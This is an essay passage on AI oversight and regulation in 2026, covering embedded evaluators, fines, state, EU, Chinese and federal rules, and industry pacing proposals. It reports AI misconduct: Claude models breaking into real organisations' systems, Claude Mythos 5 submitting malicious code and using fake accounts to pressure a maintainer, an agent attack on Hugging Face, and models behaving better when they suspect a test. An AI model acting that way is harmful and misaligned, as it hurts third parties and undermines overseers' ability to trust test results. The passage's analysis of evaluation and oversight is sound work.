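Until recently, outside evaluators usually saw only the final version of a model, shortly before its release. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) argues that such tests could not have caught the problem behind the attack on Hugging Face, because that problem arose much earlier in development. A model can do damage inside the company long before release, for example by tampering with its successor. The danger also depends on the company's precautions, such as whether it monitors every use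 of the model, and testing the model alone cannot reveal this.

In July 2026, after searching about 141,000 transcripts of cybersecurity tests, Anthropic disclosed three incidents in which Claude models had broken into real organisations' systems. While gathering transcripts to share with METR in August, staff noticed a set that the search had missed and found a fourth incident in it. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) reports that they then scanned about 481 million transcripts and found nothing else as serious. Anthropic might not have found the fourth incident if it hadn't had to prepare evidence for an outsider.

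Evaluators with more access can also compare a company's public statements with its internal ones. In August Anthropic said publicly that AI was speeding up its research significantly, "but not yet by a factor of 2". The threshold in its safety policy is a doubling of the pace of progress. In the private version, Anthropic's central estimate was just under 2. It thought this was more likely too high than too low, but called a figure above 2 plausible. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that METR used the private data to calculate that one leading indicator implied a factor of 1.97. Anthropic's public statement was defensible, but people who read only that would have thought the threshold was further away than Anthropic's own researchers did. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) concluded that the models Anthropic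 had in July may already have crossed the threshold, though METR agreed that the catastrophic risk from them was low.

### Evaluators inside the companies

An *embedded evaluator* is an outside assessor with ongoing, employee-like access to a developer's staff, systems and records. In September 2026 Amodei committed Anthropic to the idea, and Altman promised the same for OpenAI.

In February and March 2026, Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI each let the outside evaluator METR test their most capable internal models and read the models' unedited reasoning, according to METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026). Anthropic went further on October 15, announcing that six METR employees now had company equipment, desks and internal tools. They have almost the same access as Anthropic's own risk-assessment team, according to 春夏冬's *アンソロピック、第三者評価機関METRの6人に社員並みの社内権限 リスク分析の公表に拒否権持たず*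 (2026). Anthropic can't veto what they publish but can require some redactions.

OpenAI signed agreements with four organisations in November. The arrangements differ a good deal:

| Evaluator | Scope | Access | Publication |
|---|---|---|---|
| METR at Anthropic | Risk across the company | Six people with employee-like access | No veto; Anthropic can redact |
| Apollo Research at OpenAI | Whether models secretly work against their developers | Six people for four months; selected models, training records and researchers | Two reports; OpenAI can ask for redactions |
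| METR at OpenAI | Misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run | Versions of the model, transcripts and monitoring records from that run | Independent, with redactions |
| Transluce at OpenAI | The quality of OpenAI's own alignment tests | Six weeks; a handful of models, selected tests and many transcripts | Nothing about models that only OpenAI uses |
| Goodfire at OpenAI | Models' internal workings during training | Interpretability researchers on site | Mainly for OpenAI's researchers, with some public findings |

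NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) found the programme much more restrictive than the "employee level" access Altman had promised. Transluce, a nonprofit research laboratory, agrees in *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* that the access is "not comparable" to an employee's, but calls it valuable. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, praises OpenAI's choice of evaluators and thinks the programme may satisfy the White House accord, but not Altman's pledge. He also thinks Goodfire's role looks more like contract work than outside assessment.

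There are some good reasons to limit publication, since a report might help criminals attack a system or help rivals train a better model. According to METR, Anthropic said it redacted METR's October assessment to remove "confidential information that could accelerate other AI developers". If Anthropic was right, publishing the full assessment would have sped up the race. But the company that decides what is confidential also has an interest in how the findings look. Apollo's agreement deals with this by ruling out redactions made only because a finding is unfavourable.

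METR, Apollo and Transluce can all tell readers when redactions have affected their conclusions. Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) calls this right to explain the limits of its work "meta-transparency". The right makes it harder for a company to present a weak assessment as an endorsement, but readers still cannot judge the missing evidence.

Transluce's agreement leaves an unusually large gap between what its staff can examine and what they can publish. They will examine at least one model that nobody outside OpenAI can use, but they can't publish results about any such model. The Hugging Face attack involved models under test, so if a similar problem arose, the public might not hear about it from Transluce until after a release. However, Transluce will give its complete findings to the OpenAI Foundation's Safety and Security Committee, which can stop a release.

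The protocols in OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* also let the company ask evaluators to delay publication, which gives it time to fix a flaw before attackers read about it. But even a short delay can mean the report comes out after a newer model has replaced the one it describes.

Some evaluators avoid being paid by the companies they assess. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) notes that METR took no money from Anthropic for its October assessment, but Anthropic gave it free use of its models. Transluce is also unpaid, though OpenAI covers its computing costs and provides equipment. In August METR announced that it had raised about $71 million in commitments in six months, so losing a developer's goodwill would hurt it less than it would hurt a small consultancy. But METR still can't do its assessments unless the developer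 grants it access.

Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) lists other evaluators, including the consulting firm Accenture and SecureBio, which works on biological risks. They have less access than METR and less freedom to publish. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026) reports that Hugging Face is discussing a similar role, and that its policy chief, Irene Solaiman, said evaluators' expertise and repeatable tests matter as well as access.

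### The comparison with bank examiners

Amodei compares embedded evaluators to the government supervisors who work inside large banks. They are most alike in their daily work, since both sit among the staff, read internal records and ask questions over months. A resident examiner is more likely than a visitor to notice when staff don't follow a written procedure.

American bank examiners have a legal right of access, so a bank can't ask them to leave. They can question its officers under oath, and their agencies can fine the bank, remove an executive or order the bank to stop a practice. METR has none of these powers. In *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*, Gyges (2026) concludes that it is not, because Anthropic can withdraw whatever authority it has given METR. Gyges adds that METR is too small and too close to the people it assesses. METR has disclosed that some of its staff have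 strong social ties to employees of AI companies and that it shares a building with some of them.

The criticism about authority is right, and it still applies despite Anthropic's later promise not to veto METR's reports. The October assessment was also small. It took the equivalent of about two and a half full-time staff over eleven weeks, while in 2012 the main regulator of national banks had about 65 examiners at JPMorgan Chase alone. The social ties are harder to avoid, because few people understand frontier models well enough to evaluate them and many of those people know each other. Rules about conflicts of interest would help, and OpenAI's protocols include conflict disclosures and cooling-off periods.

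Those 65 examiners also failed to stop JPMorgan's London traders from losing about $6.2 billion that year. A US Senate investigation found that the bank had kept information from its regulator and that the regulator had missed warning signs. Supervisors did find problems at Silicon Valley Bank, but 31 of their findings were still unresolved when it failed in 2023, according to the Federal Reserve's own review. Legal powers help only if examiners know where to look and their superiors act quickly, and AI changes faster than banking.

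METR serves the public better than bank examiners do in one respect, because it publishes its conclusions, while examiners' reports on individual banks are confidential by law. Anthropic's customers, investors and employees can read METR's conclusions and decide what to do. That gives Anthropic a reason to care about METR's opinion, though Anthropic isn't required to follow it.

### Why METR agreed that the risk was low

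An outside review can support a developer's safety claim without giving much reassurance. Anthropic concluded that, as of July 2026, there was a low risk of catastrophe from misaligned models, meaning models that pursue goals their developers didn't intend. In METR's *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) gave the same conclusion as their best guess, but mainly because the models weren't yet capable enough to cause a catastrophe. They gave much less weight to Anthropic's safeguards or to evidence that its training had given the models good goals.

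A developer can argue that a model is safe because it has no tendency to cause harm, because monitors would stop it, or because it lacks the ability. The argument from lack of ability is the easiest to test, and it was good enough for the models METR reviewed. METR had already relied on this argument in 2025, when it agreed that Claude Opus 4 posed little risk of catastrophic sabotage, partly because of the model's limited capabilities. But the argument will stop working as models improve, and at the current pace developers will soon have to rely on the other two.

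Jurkovic and colleagues did not think those arguments were ready. They called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and weren't confident that existing methods would detect a higher risk. After seeing some examples left out of the public version, they thought Anthropic's monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested.

METR wrote this review under older terms than its embedded staff have. It saw Anthropic's internal report but not the evidence behind it. Anthropic could have vetoed the whole review, but it didn't, and it redacted nothing. METR published its criticisms. That is some evidence that Anthropic tolerates criticism, at least when the overall verdict is favourable. Nobody has yet seen what would happen if METR concluded that the risk was high and Anthropic had to give up a release as a result.

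### Models that suspect a test

A model may behave better when it notices it is being tested. In December 2026, the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests frontier models, reported in *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* that a pre-release version of Claude Mythos 5.2 considered that it might be in an alignment test in 96% of cases.

A calculation shows why this weakens the evidence. Suppose you think there is a 10% chance that a model has dangerous goals, and that such a model would misbehave in one scenario in ten when it didn't suspect a test. If it never suspected one, 100 scenarios without misbehaviour would reduce your 10% to almost zero. Now suppose it suspects a test 96% of the time and always behaves well when it does. It would then misbehave in only 0.4% of scenarios and have a 67% chance of behaving well in all 100, so your estimate should fall only from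 10% to about 7%. You would need about 2,500 scenarios to learn as much as from 100 with an unsuspecting model.

Testers can't easily tell whether a model behaves well because it has good goals or because it suspects that it is being tested. Even a model that raises the possibility of a test may not believe it, and one with good goals would behave well either way. In July 2026, during one of the institute's tests, Claude Mythos 5 submitted malicious code to a real software project and used fake accounts to pressure its maintainer. When the institute repeated the scenario, newer Claude models attacked less often, but their output also stated more often that they were being tested. Anthropic and the institute disagree about whether better training or suspicion of being tested explains the improvement, according to XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious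 Code* (2026).

Suspicion doesn't explain all the misbehaviour. When the institute told Mythos 5 that its target was a real, unrelated person, the model attacked just as often. Tests can still reveal some misbehaviour, so a bad result remains strong evidence, but good results are less reassuring than they used to be.

Embedded evaluators can partly avoid this problem by studying what models do in ordinary work. Apollo plans to examine whether OpenAI's models have tried to undermine their developers' control during internal use, when they have less reason to expect a test. It will also check whether monitors could detect the reasoning behind such an attempt. Someone with access only to the finished model can't get either kind of evidence.

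### Employees who speak up

Staff often know about a problem before any evaluator does. Two OpenAI employees warned executives about poor monitoring months before the Hugging Face attack, and the public learned of the warnings only because reporters saw the emails.

AI companies can discourage employees from speaking out. Until 2024 OpenAI asked departing employees to sign agreements not to criticise it, and those who refused risked losing shares they had already earned. It dropped the practice after the news site Vox exposed it. The following month, 13 current and former employees of OpenAI and Google DeepMind published an open letter, *A Right to Warn about Advanced Artificial Intelligence*. They asked companies to stop banning criticism about risks and to let staff report concerns anonymously to the board, regulators and an independent expert body. They pointed out that ordinary whistleblower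 laws mostly protect people who report illegal acts, while many dangerous things an AI company might do are legal. California has since passed a law that protects some AI employees who report catastrophic risks.

Embedded evaluators give staff someone else to talk to, but Apollo can't publish information from conversations with OpenAI's employees unless the company formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently. This rule keeps rumours out of its reports, but if an employee describes a meeting that left no written record and OpenAI won't confirm what happened, Apollo can report only that the company declined to confirm something. An employee who wants the public to know the details would still have to go to a journalist.

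## Can national law hold every developer to one standard?

A journalist can embarrass a developer, but only a government can order it and its rivals to make the same changes at the same time. A common rule could therefore remove much of the competitive disadvantage of being careful.

If we add a legal minimum to Armstrong and colleagues' race model, the leader can end up taking much more care than the law requires. In the earlier example, with a lead of 0.3 and enmity of 1, the leader chose a safety level of only 0.3. Suppose a law requires both teams to keep their safety level at 0.5 or more. Because the second team can't go below 0.5, the leader can raise its own level to 0.8 and still finish first, which cuts the chance of disaster from 70% to 20%. But this works only if the leader expects the second team to obey. If the second team can secretly ignore the law, the leader goes back to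 0.3.

### When a fine deters

A company that cares only about money will obey a law if

p × F > G,

where p is the chance that the authorities catch and fine it, F is the fine, and G is what the company gains by breaking the law.

New York's Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act, which takes effect on January 1, 2027, sets a maximum fine of $1 million for a first violation. According to its securities filing, Anthropic's revenue in the third quarter of 2026 was about $17 billion, or $1 million about every eight minutes.

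The European Union's AI Act sets a much higher maximum fine for developers of *general-purpose models*, which can do many different tasks. The maximum is 3% of the company's worldwide turnover in the previous financial year or €15 million, whichever is higher, so it lags behind the growth of a fast-growing company. At its third-quarter rate, Anthropic's turnover is $68 billion a year, and 3% of that is about $2 billion. A year earlier, its turnover was $1.4 billion a quarter, which would make the maximum $168 million.

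Some U.S. federal proposals have used daily fines instead. A 2025 bill by Senators Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal would have fined developers at least $1 million a day for deploying a model without federal evaluation, according to Biometric Update's *Bill before Congress would push federal oversight into frontier AI*. A House draft from June 2026 allowed fines of up to $1 million per violation per day, according to IAPP's *A view from DC*.

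Suppose a company could gain $100 million by skipping a round of tests to release a model early. For Anthropic, that is just over half a day's revenue.

| Penalty | Largest fine | Chance of being fined needed to deter |
|---|---|---|
| New York, first violation | $1 million | Even certainty isn't enough |
| New York, repeat violation | $3 million | Even certainty isn't enough |
| EU, at Anthropic's 2025 rate | $168 million | 60% |
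| $1 million a day for 180 days | $180 million | 56% |
| EU, at Anthropic's 2026 rate | $2.04 billion | 5% |

Better inspection can't make New York's fine a deterrent here, because a company certain to pay it would still be $99 million better off. Even the maximum fines the legislature first passed, $10 million and $30 million, would have been too small. The legislature later reduced them in amendments that Cooley's *New York's Frontier AI Law Gets a California Makeover* (2026) describes.

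The calculation leaves out some reasons to obey. A company may commit several violations at once, and it can lose customers and staff if it is caught. An order to withdraw a model could also hurt it far more than a fine. Losing a week's revenue, for example, would cost Anthropic about $1.3 billion. A power to block or withdraw models is therefore likely to influence a rich company more than any fine the American states have set.

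### What three American states require

California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, was the first of these laws. According to METR's summary of the laws (2026), it covers companies that have trained a model with more than 10^26 computing operations, and most of its duties apply only to those with annual revenue above $500 million. It is meant to prevent catastrophes that kill or injure more than 50 people or cause over $1 billion in damage.

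California's AI safety law requires each large developer to publish a frontier safety framework and review it every year. Before releasing a new model, the developer must publish a report that includes the results of its catastrophic risk assessments, as Brookings' *What is California's AI safety law* explains. It must report a critical safety incident to the state's Office of Emergency Services within 15 days, or within 24 hours if people are in imminent danger. The attorney general can sue for up to $1 million per violation.

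Under SB 53, a developer that violates its own framework breaks the law, but it can change the framework if it publishes the new version and its reasons within 30 days. The law had been in force for almost two months when Anthropic dropped its promise to pause, and did not prevent the change.

The law also does little to reveal violations. *Why SB 53 Would be Inadequate as a Federal Standard* (2025), by the campaign group Americans for Responsible Innovation, points out that California has no systematic check on compliance and depends on journalists, whistleblowers and the attorney general's suspicions. The law's defenders reply that it was meant to produce evidence for later laws. *Trust but Verify* (Singer, Bateman and colleagues, 2026) calls it a "critical first step" that lets companies design their own precautions while officials check what they claim. Singer and colleagues also think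 California needs better evaluation and a response to recursive self-improvement.

New York copied most of California's approach but gave developers only 72 hours to report an incident. Future of Privacy Forum's *SB 53 RAISE Act Comparison Chart* (2026) also notes that New York's regulator can write detailed rules itself, while California relies on recommendations to its legislature. This difference matters for the compute threshold because developers need fewer operations to reach the same ability as algorithms improve, so a fixed threshold gradually stops covering models it was meant to cover.

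Illinois's SB 315, signed in July 2026, requires an independent audit of each large developer's safety practices every year from 2028. GW Regulatory Studies Center's *Divergence and Convergence in AI Regulation* (2026) describes the three state laws as an apparently coordinated set, with disclosure in California, an oversight office in New York and audits in Illinois. The audits should make it harder to hide a violation, but the maximum fines in all three states are between $1 million and $3 million.

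### Europe and China

The EU's act applies to any company that offers a general-purpose model in Europe, wherever the company is based. Developers must document their models and publish a summary of their training data. If training a model took more than 10^25 operations, a tenth of California's threshold, the law presumes that the model poses a *systemic risk*. Its developer must then test it, reduce the risks, protect it from theft and report serious incidents to the European Commission's AI Office. A voluntary code of practice sets out one way to meet these duties. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google signed it, but Meta refused.

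The Commission can demand documents, examine a model and order a company to restrict or withdraw it. Developers' duties began in August 2025, but the Commission could not enforce them until August 2, 2026, and developers of models released before the duties began have until August 2027 to comply. Europe has the strongest powers of any of these governments to punish a frontier developer, but by early December it had held them for only four months, which is little time to show whether it will use them against a large American company.

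Since August 2023, China has required any company whose generative AI service could influence public opinion to pass a security assessment and register with the Cyberspace Administration of China before offering it to the Chinese public. Under a national standard, developers should test with at least 2,000 questions, and the model should refuse at least 95% of those it is supposed to refuse. Regulators can suspend a service that breaks the rules.

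These checks give the Chinese state real power over Moonshot and DeepSeek, but they mainly concern chatbot output, especially political content. An outsider can learn little from them about whether a model could break out of a test or help build a weapon. The 2023 rules also exempt models that a company doesn't offer to the public in China, including those it uses only for its own research. Official guidance published in 2025 discusses people losing control of AI, but it isn't binding.

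### Three federal bills

The United States has no general law requiring approval before an AI model is released, but its government has been giving approval informally. When OpenAI launched GPT-5.6 in the summer of 2026, it limited access to a small group of partners at the government's request. The administration then allowed a broad release. The Center for American Progress, a think tank, describes this as government approval becoming an established practice. Without published standards, companies can't easily plan for approval, and outsiders can't tell whether officials are treating rivals equally.

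Three proposals before Congress in December 2026 would put such powers into law. All three would create a regulator in the Commerce Department that could block dangerous models. Hashim, Irwin and Ford (2026), in *The strongest AI bills yet*, compare them:

| Proposal | Approval before release | Who inspects | Limits on pace |
|---|---|---|---|
| FRONTIER Act | Not required, though the government can block a model | Independent organisations | None directly |
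| MONITOR Act | Required for advanced models | Independent organisations | None directly |
| SAFE AI Act | Models must meet government standards, and the Commerce Secretary can block release | Government evaluators inside the companies | The regulator can limit growth in capabilities or in the resources behind it |

The SAFE AI Act goes furthest. It would give government evaluators a legal right to be inside the companies, which METR lacks at Anthropic. The regulator could require "meaningful human oversight", which Hashim and colleagues think would let it ban fully automated AI research. Limiting speed would also make it more difficult for companies to offset safety requirements by racing harder, as they do in Gan's model.

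SAFE would also make developers liable for unintended actions their models take against third parties. Hashim and colleagues mention no comparable provision in the other two bills. Congresswoman Sara Jacobs, one of SAFE's sponsors, wants Americans' safety never to depend "on a company's promise", according to her office's statement, *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation* (2026).

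The bill's main weakness is its timetable. The Commerce Secretary could issue emergency orders to halt a model almost immediately, but most other measures would start after 18 months. If Congress passed the bill in January 2027, those measures would begin in July 2028, four months after OpenAI hopes to have an automated researcher. The bill is also still a discussion draft, with one Republican backer.

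Government inspection is useful only if the agency has enough qualified staff. The Institute for Security and Technology's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026) makes this point about the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), the Commerce Department's testing centre. A rule requiring tests before release will do little if CAISI can't keep up with releases. The institute adds that with only about five frontier companies, government testing could be faster and more independent than a new industry of private assessors.

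Private assessors can hire more freely and pay better, but their reliability depends heavily on who chooses them. Before the 2008 financial crisis, banks picked and paid the agencies that rated their mortgage bonds, and the agencies gave top ratings to many bonds that later failed. A regulator could avoid this conflict of interest by assigning assessors itself and charging the companies a fee.

### Rules that start at release

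Approval before release would not have prevented the attack on Hugging Face, because the models involved were still being tested. Suhas Subramanyam, a co-sponsor of the FRONTIER Act, responded by seeking rules on containing models during development (Kelley, 2026, *Lawmaker pushes for AI containment language in FRONTIER Act*). In a September letter published by ARI (2026), organisations including Consumer Reports and Public Citizen asked the Senate to require independent evaluation before internal use as well as before release.

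Existing laws partly cover internal use. California and New York require large developers to send regulators a summary of the catastrophic risks from using their models internally, normally every three months. But Anthropic replaced Claude Fable 5 after about three months, so a quarterly summary could arrive after the company had moved on to its next model. The EU's act exempts research, testing and development before a model goes on the market, although companies that signed the code agreed to assess risks throughout a model's life.

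One reason to wait until release is that developers produce many versions of a model, and requiring permission to run each one would stop ordinary research, including safety research. AEI's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026) objects to detailed rules more generally, arguing that AI changes faster than such rules can and that mandatory transparency is therefore the right starting point.

Amodei supported that approach until 2026, but in *Policy on the AI Exponential* he now wants frontier models to go through testing like that for aircraft, with a government power to block or reverse their release. In the United States, a new aircraft needs a special certificate before its first test flight, not just before it carries passengers, because it could crash on people who never agreed to the test. A law could similarly leave small experiments alone and require checks before a developer gives a model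 internet access or lets it do much of the company's research. The SAFE AI Act comes closest to this by requiring tests before internal deployment.

### Is liability enough?

Some people would rather have courts make developers pay for the harm they cause. A company knows more about its models than any regulator, and if it must pay for accidents, it has a reason to look for dangers that no rule mentions. Under this approach, it also doesn't need permission to release a model. In 2024, California's legislature passed SB 1047, which relied partly on liability, but the governor vetoed it. State bills then emphasized transparency more and liability less, according to the Carnegie Endowment (2025).

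Liability works best for accidents small enough for the developer to pay for. Anthropic was worth about $1.5 trillion in November, based on its share price. If one of its models caused $15 trillion of damage, victims could recover at most a tenth of that, and probably much less, because the accident would also destroy most of the company's value. They might also be unable to prove which model caused the harm, or that a more careful developer would have prevented it. And if people lost control of a very capable AI, there might be no working court to sue in.

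Amodei therefore argues for regulation in addition to existing liability, in a passage that Mowshowitz quotes and agrees with. Companies would still pay damages when they failed to take reasonable care, and obeying an AI safety law would not protect them from lawsuits. This seems right, because a company protected by compliance would have little reason to fix a danger the regulator had missed. But victims must prove more under fault-based liability than under a rule that makes a developer pay whenever its model attacks someone, which is why the details of SAFE's liability provision matter so much.

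### Who should make the rules?

A common standard seems to imply a single national law that overrides state laws, which Americans call *federal preemption*. Supporters say companies can't sensibly follow 50 different sets of rules. States have introduced nearly 1,200 AI bills and enacted 150 of them, according to the GW Regulatory Studies Center, although most have nothing to do with catastrophic risk. The three main frontier laws are also quite similar, so companies face less of a patchwork than you might expect from the number of bills. IAPP's *The new frontier* describes how New York amended its act within months to match California's.

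In June 2026, Representatives Jay Obernolte and Lori Trahan proposed a broad federal framework that would have overridden state laws for three years (Roll Call, *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws*, 2026). Bullock (2026), in *Congress Should Do Something*, called it the best federal proposal so far on frontier safety but thought the override would make it harmful overall. Some conservatives also objected, including Texas Republican Chip Roy, who called preemption a "non-starter" (Washington Examiner, *The pitfalls facing the bipartisan AI regulation bill*).

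The sponsors' next version, the FRONTIER Act, had a narrower override. It would have overridden new state laws on audits, incident reports and risk disclosures for frontier models, according to the Foundation for American Innovation's *The FRONTIER Act is Congress's best*. By December, none of the three federal proposals would override stronger state laws.

A national minimum that states can exceed is enough to stop companies undercutting one another below that level. It also protects the public if Congress passes a weak law and then loses interest. But a state can't easily control work that companies can move. On December 7, California senators introduced a package that includes a temporary moratorium on self-improving AI, according to KTVU's *California senators introduce 'landmark' AI bills* (2026). If only California adopted it, developers could move that research to Texas. Limiting the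 pace of AI development therefore requires at least a national law, while a state can enforce rules on publication and incident reporting against any company that does business there.

### Rules written by the companies

*Regulatory capture* happens when an industry gains so much influence over its regulation that the rules serve it instead of the public. Frontier developers have unusual opportunities for this because they employ many of the people who understand the technology. Anthropic's chief executive says the company helped pass all three state laws. One *Trust but Verify* author has since joined Anthropic, and a member of the paper's advisory group has joined OpenAI.

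In October 2026 Politico obtained a draft federal bill that Anthropic had been showing to members of Congress. According to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Quietly Pitches Congress a Draft AI Safety Bill, Politico Reports* (2026), the bill would let the government block a model only if it posed a foreseeable and imminent risk of killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or of causing more than $1 billion in damage, through a biological weapon, a cyberattack or the model escaping its developer's control. Developers could pay their own evaluators, provided the payment didn't depend on the results. The bill would also have overridden some state laws.

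Hashim (2026) argued in *Anthropic's weak AI bill undermines its 'safety first' approach* that the bill was much weaker than the FRONTIER Act and might make it harder to stop a dangerous release than it already was. Anthropic replied that the bill contained "sensible policies" it had publicly supported since June. A high threshold for blocking a release has a legitimate purpose. It helps prevent officials from using a vague power to favour one company over another, and Amodei had asked for protection against that. But "imminent" is a poor test for a risk that is hard to measure. Anthropic itself has said that biological tests can leave it unclear how dangerous a model is, and under this wording an unclear result would favour release.

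In his November essay, Amodei asked for more than the October draft contained, including embedded evaluators and limits on speed. He also said federal law should mainly set a minimum and states should be free to go further in most areas. A company trying only to protect its profits would probably not ask for a limit on its own growth unless it expected the limit to hurt rivals more.

Capture can also work by keeping small competitors out. The state laws mostly avoid this because only a few companies currently meet their thresholds, according to KPMG's *State AI Safety Laws*. A licensing system like MONITOR's carries more risk, since a new company is less likely than an established one to survive a long approval process.

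A regulator needs its own experts and equipment. If it knows less than the companies do, it will depend on them even if they are excluded from the discussion. The *Trahan Obernolte AI Framework FAQ* (Office of Rep. Trahan, 2026) put CAISI's annual funding at $15 million, about two hours of Anthropic's revenue, and proposed raising that funding to $100 million.

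## Can rival companies slow down together?

If developers agreed to slow down together, they could do it sooner than Congress could make them. In 2026 the leaders of several companies said they wanted something like this. They called it *pacing*, which means limiting how fast AI capabilities advance, without stopping development, so that safety work can keep up.

### From a statement to a plan

When Anthropic called for a pause in June 2026, one person quoted by Scientific American said that Elon Musk "would never slow down". *Pacing the Frontier*, which employees signed a month later, asked only that the US government support an international effort to develop tools for pacing automated AI research, so that a slowdown would be possible if people decided they needed one. John Schulman, chief scientist of the developer Thinking Machines, signed it but said he would also like companies to start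 designing these tools before the government got involved.

In September the companies' leaders went further. OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, made his own call for pacing, and Amodei published a plan with three steps:

1. Every frontier developer takes in embedded evaluators, who can confirm that it is keeping its commitments.
2. Companies in democratic countries agree on common safety standards and on limits to the rate of unchecked progress.
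3. Democratic governments try to coordinate with authoritarian ones, as far as that is possible and they can verify compliance.

Altman, Musk and Demis Hassabis, who runs Google DeepMind, endorsed the idea. Anthropic committed only to the first step, which it could take alone.

Amodei thinks a pause made little sense in 2023, when campaigners first proposed one. The models of that time couldn't act coherently in the world or deceive anyone in a significant way, so researchers would have had little to study. He argues that today's models misbehave in informative ways, and that an extra year or two of alignment work before models reach critical levels of capability could greatly reduce the risk. He was also in a hurry because he feared that within 6 to 12 months, a swarm of agents like the one that attacked Hugging Face could take over the entire internet and do hundreds of billions of dollars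 of damage.

By October, companies were discussing specific limits. According to The Information's *OpenAI's 'Pacing 2.0' Problem*, Altman described to his employees three proposals the industry had considered. OpenAI and Anthropic then published their own versions within about a week of each other in late November.

### Waiting before a model helps to build the next

Lotz (2026) reports in *Anthropic CEO delays model training, urges AI guardrails* that Anthropic will now wait 14 days after training any model that "advances the frontier" before using it in research to make future models more capable. Staff can keep using the older model in the meantime. Amodei calls this an experiment and a small first step, and he wants the law to require a wait of 60 to 90 days.

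The fourteen-day wait interrupts recursive self-improvement at the point where a model would start speeding up work on its successor. It also gives testers time to find problems before the model can influence that successor. METR had about the same amount of time to test Claude Mythos 5.1 in September.

How much time a wait costs depends on how much better the new model is at research. Suppose that a company would take 90 days to develop its next model if it could use the new one immediately, and that the new one makes research g times as fast as the old one does. A wait of w days then adds

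w × (1 − 1/g)

days to the project, because the company works at the old speed during the wait and at the new speed afterwards.

| Length of wait | Added delay if research is 20% faster | Added delay if research is twice as fast |
|---|---|---|
| 14 days | 2 days | 7 days |
| 60 days | 10 days | 30 days |
| 90 days | 15 days | 45 days |

So Anthropic might lose only two days out of 90 under its rule. But a waiting period has an advantage over the other proposals because its effect grows with AI's contribution to research, without anyone having to decide which level of capability is dangerous. The rule also can't delay a new model's successor by more than the length of the wait, however good the new model is.

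A company could get round the rule by using unfinished versions of a model while training is officially still going on, or by improving its models in small steps and saying that no step advances the frontier. It could also let the new model write software or training data during the wait and describe this as safety work or ordinary engineering. An embedded evaluator who can read the usage records could catch some of this, but only if the rule defines when training ends and which research counts.

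### Postponing a training run

Anthropic also delayed the pretraining of its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January. *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026) quotes Amodei's essay, in which he says the company had decided to require better alignment and security for its next generation of models than it had at the time. No incident had prompted the delay, which he wanted to use mainly to protect the model's weights and improve its alignment.

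Amodei calls six weeks "very substantial" in a race where the leading American companies are rarely more than a few months apart. Six weeks is nearly half of the 93 days by which Moonshot's best model trailed the public frontier in December. One commenter on the post noted that Anthropic was also moving a significant number of researchers from capabilities to safety work, which could matter more than the delay if they stay there.

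A company that starts training a model six weeks late may finish less than six weeks late. Its researchers can spend that time improving their training methods, and in January the company may have more chips. It can also keep using reinforcement learning to improve the models it already has. An outsider would need the company's original schedule to find out how much the delay slowed it down.

### Capping how well a model predicts text

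A more ambitious approach is to limit capability itself, which requires a way to measure it. In *Perplexity and Intelligence*, Pachocki (2026) suggests using *perplexity*, a measure of how uncertain a model is when it predicts text. He argues that most of what modern AI can do comes from training a very good predictor on a huge amount of data, and that other techniques mainly put those abilities to use.

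To compute perplexity, a tester takes text that the model has not seen and splits it into pieces called *tokens*, usually words or parts of words. The model reads the text in order and gives a probability to each possible next token. If it gave the N tokens that really came next the probabilities p₁, p₂ and so on up to pₙ, then

loss = −(ln p₁ + ln p₂ + … + ln pₙ) / N

perplexity = e^loss.

Suppose a text has four tokens and the model gave them probabilities of 1/2, 1/4, 1/8 and 1/4. Their product is 1/256, and the perplexity is the fourth root of 256, which is 4. On average, the model was as uncertain as if it had been choosing among four equally likely tokens. A better predictor has lower perplexity and lower loss.

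A model's perplexity depends on how the tester splits the text into tokens. If the model gives a text a probability of 1/256, its perplexity is 4 when the text counts as four tokens and 16 when it counts as two. Companies split text differently and test on different data, so they can't compare their published figures directly. They would need a common test text and a score per character or byte.

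OpenAI published its scores for models going back to GPT-3.5, which Pachocki admits gives competitors a clearer picture of where the company stands. *Anthropic Publishes Claude's Loss Curve* (Faisal, 2026) reports a loss of about 0.90 for GPT-4o, o1 and o3, and about 0.876 for GPT-4.5. This difference means that GPT-4.5 gives each correct piece of text a probability only 2 or 3% higher on average, but over 1,000 pieces it makes the whole passage more than 100 million times as probable.

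OpenAI's pretraining hardly improved between GPT-4 in 2023 and GPT-5.2 almost three years later, but it improved a great deal by GPT-6.2, and OpenAI's next internal model is better still. *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* (2026), a post on Mowshowitz's blog Don't Worry About the Vase, takes this as further evidence that progress is accelerating. It also mentions the philosopher Toby Ord's concern that this pattern might come from how OpenAI measured it. OpenAI concedes that it had little unseen text to test on.

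Pachocki's proposal is for developers to adopt common limits based on loss and other measurements. None of them would cross a limit until its ability to understand and monitor its models had reached a particular milestone. For example, developers might stop at a loss of 0.80 until they could show that their monitors caught nearly all attempts at sabotage. (The numbers and the milestone are invented, because OpenAI has not proposed any.)

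Better algorithms are already making the compute thresholds in existing laws less useful. Faisal reports that most of the Claude models Anthropic released in 2026 took less compute to train than California's threshold. The main advantage of a limit on perplexity over a limit on compute is that it would still work if developers found a way to reach the same score with less compute.

### Anthropic's objections to the cap

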